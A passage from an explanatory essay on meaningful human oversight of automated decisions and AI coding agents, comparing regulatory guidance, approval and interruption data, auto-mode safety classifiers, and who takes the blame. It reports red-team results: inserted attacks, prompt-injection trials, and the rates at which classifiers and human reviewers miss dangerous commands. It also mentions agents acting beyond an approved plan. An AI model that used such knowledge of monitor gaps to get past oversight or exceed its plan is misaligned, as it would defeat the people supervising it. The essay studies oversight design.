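The Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance on the equivalent EU rule in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance calls for manageable workloads, appropriate timing, real authority to override and enough knowledge of AI. It also calls for continuing monitoring, which includes tracking how often reviewers override the system. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the consultation draft went further by suggesting "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants errors to see whether reviewers notice.

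An override rate has the same weakness as an approval rate. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or its recommendations may usually have been right. Planting errors would help distinguish these explanations, so it is the better test.

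The guidance may not be binding. Respondents to the consultation asked whether it would have regulatory force or be advisory, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

| Text | Overload | Time pressure | Authority pressure | Lack of competence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not named | Not named | Reviewers need authority | Reviewers need competence and training | System logs |
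| EDPS paper | Named | Named | Named | Named | Recommends external audits |
| ICO draft guidance | Not named | Not named | Reviewers need authority to change the decision | Reviewers need training and qualifications | Record of the person's involvement |
| Dutch guidance | Manageable workload | Appropriate timing | Real authority to override | Knowledge of AI | Monitoring, including override rates |

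None of these texts sets a minimum catch rate. A company could meet most of the requirements by giving Petra training, formal authority and a complete log, even if she misses half the bad requests every afternoon.

### Changing the conditions or the reviewer

Once the auditor knows the cause, the obvious remedy is to change that one condition. Petra needs fewer requests, Samir needs a later cut-off or earlier submissions, and Joan needs a manager who doesn't answer to the directors. Owen needs training, or requests he can judge.

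The wrong remedy can be expensive and achieve nothing. If a lighter load raised Petra's late catch rate to 85%, she would catch 100 of the 120 planted cases instead of 86. The same change would do little for Owen, who misses most bad requests at every hour, or for Joan, who had time to see what was wrong. The company should repeat the planted cases after each change. If the figures don't improve, the remedy was probably aimed at the wrong cause.

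These changes still leave a person to decide each request. That may be the wrong design if most requests are trivial or an agent makes hundreds a day, even when the reviewer is well supported.

#### Reviewing plans

People can approve an agent's plan instead of each action, since they reject plans far more often than single prompts. The agent may still do something the plan didn't mention, but software can prevent some of these actions if the plan contains limits a program can enforce. For example, if a developer approves changes to one folder, the software could block any change outside it unless the developer approves that too.

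#### Watching and interrupting

Another option is to let the agent work and have a person stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that many Claude Code users were already moving in this direction. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure exceeded 40%.

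Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy from checking each action to active monitoring.

The data fit that interpretation but don't establish it. Someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise as approvals fell even if people weren't watching more closely. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up earlier. And many interruptions weren't made to stop a harmful action. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had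 enough help. Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons, and had no measure of how many harmful actions users failed to stop.

When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models took actions, humans had some involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Interruption suits problems that develop over minutes, such as an agent that keeps rewriting the wrong file, but it can't undo a deletion that takes less than a second. Only 0.8% of the 998,481 actions Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, but for those roughly 8,000 actions, a person would have to step in beforehand. Reid and colleagues describe a related failure in multi-agent systems, where the need for oversight can outpace people's ability to intervene.

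It is also hard to keep paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was in the car to take over if necessary. According to the EDPS, investigators found that she was watching a television show on her phone and that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was watching the road.

#### Letting software decide first

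The third alternative is to have software check every action and involve a person only when it finds a problem. Claude Code's auto mode does this, using the classifier that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals.

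Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar system. Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. This greatly reduces the number of prompts, but the figures don't show how many blocks were correct or what the classifier missed.

Outside tests of auto mode had mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

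Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The test is weak evidence about the classifier, though, because attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, even without that protection.

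### Should people stop approving routine actions?

The main argument for removing human reviewers is that they catch so little. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and many users respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. People might also pay more attention to each prompt if there were fewer, though the evidence for that is weak. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic advises policymakers not to require approval of every agent action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic benefits commercially if policymakers agree. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes independently about AI tools, also prefers auto mode to constant approvals, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection.

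Human reviewers don't reliably bring better values to a decision either. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

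The first objection is that a classifier can't explain a decision and be held accountable for it, as a clerk can. This matters most for decisions about people. Under the British test, if an organisation lets software refuse loans and has staff check one in twenty, the refusals are still solely automated. The organisation must then let applicants ask for a person to review their case. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this safeguard from human involvement before the decision. A developer's file edits don't raise this issue, so for those it may be enough to name the person who chose the classifier's rules and answers for its mistakes.

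A second worry is that software will miss new kinds of failure. This is a real danger, since some attacks still got past the strengthened classifier. But human approval helps only if people catch what the software misses, and Anthropic's experiment gives little evidence that they do. Testers rejected 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 of those 116. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. Qualified reviewers with time and their own code at stake might do better, but nobody tested that.

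The third objection is that Anthropic builds the agent, the classifier and much of the testing, so if its engineers overlook a kind of damage, all three may miss it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

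Independent checks address this problem better than routine prompts, because a developer who clicks through prompts won't notice the shared error. An organisation can test the classifier as well as its staff with planted cases, buy the agent and the classifier from different companies, and have a qualified person examine a random sample of the actions the software allowed. If none of 300 sampled actions is dangerous, at most about 1% of all allowed actions are dangerous (95% confidence).

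Software with this kind of sampling is probably better than a tired person for frequent actions that are easy to undo. The argument is much weaker for irreversible actions and decisions about people's lives, because sampling reveals mistakes only after they have happened. The EDPS also notes that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error.

### Who takes the blame

Another reason for keeping a person in the loop can be to have somebody to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

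In the Uber case, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company in 2019. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her inattention justified some blame, but Uber had designed a job that required staying alert for hours while almost nothing happened.

Organisations that responded to the Dutch consultation asked how to keep responsibility for the whole decision process from ending up with the reviewer (Dutch Data Protection Authority, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025).

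A named approver may still deter fraud by people. An employee who wants to pay a false invoice has to deceive or recruit a second person, and can't be sure that this person will approve it without looking. A reviewer whose name is in the log also has a reason to read the request. Deterrence is much less plausible for an AI agent's mistakes, since an agent that misunderstands a command isn't weighing the risk of being caught.

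Blaming reviewers for bad approvals makes them more careful only if they are able to check the requests. If one request in 100 is bad and a clerk has no time to find out which, more blame changes nothing until it is heavy enough to make the clerk refuse everything. If the clerk has time to narrow the search to two requests, one of which is bad, they will refuse both once the blame for approving a bad request is slightly greater than the trouble for refusing a good one.

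An investigation should therefore begin with what the reviewer was able to do. The EDPS uses Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer can intervene, has the relevant information, is free to override the system, and intends to do the job properly. If the first three conditions were met and the reviewer logged a phone call that never took place, the reviewer is responsible. If Petra approved a fraudulent invoice late in an overloaded shift, the log should also show who set her daily load, so that this person has to explain it.
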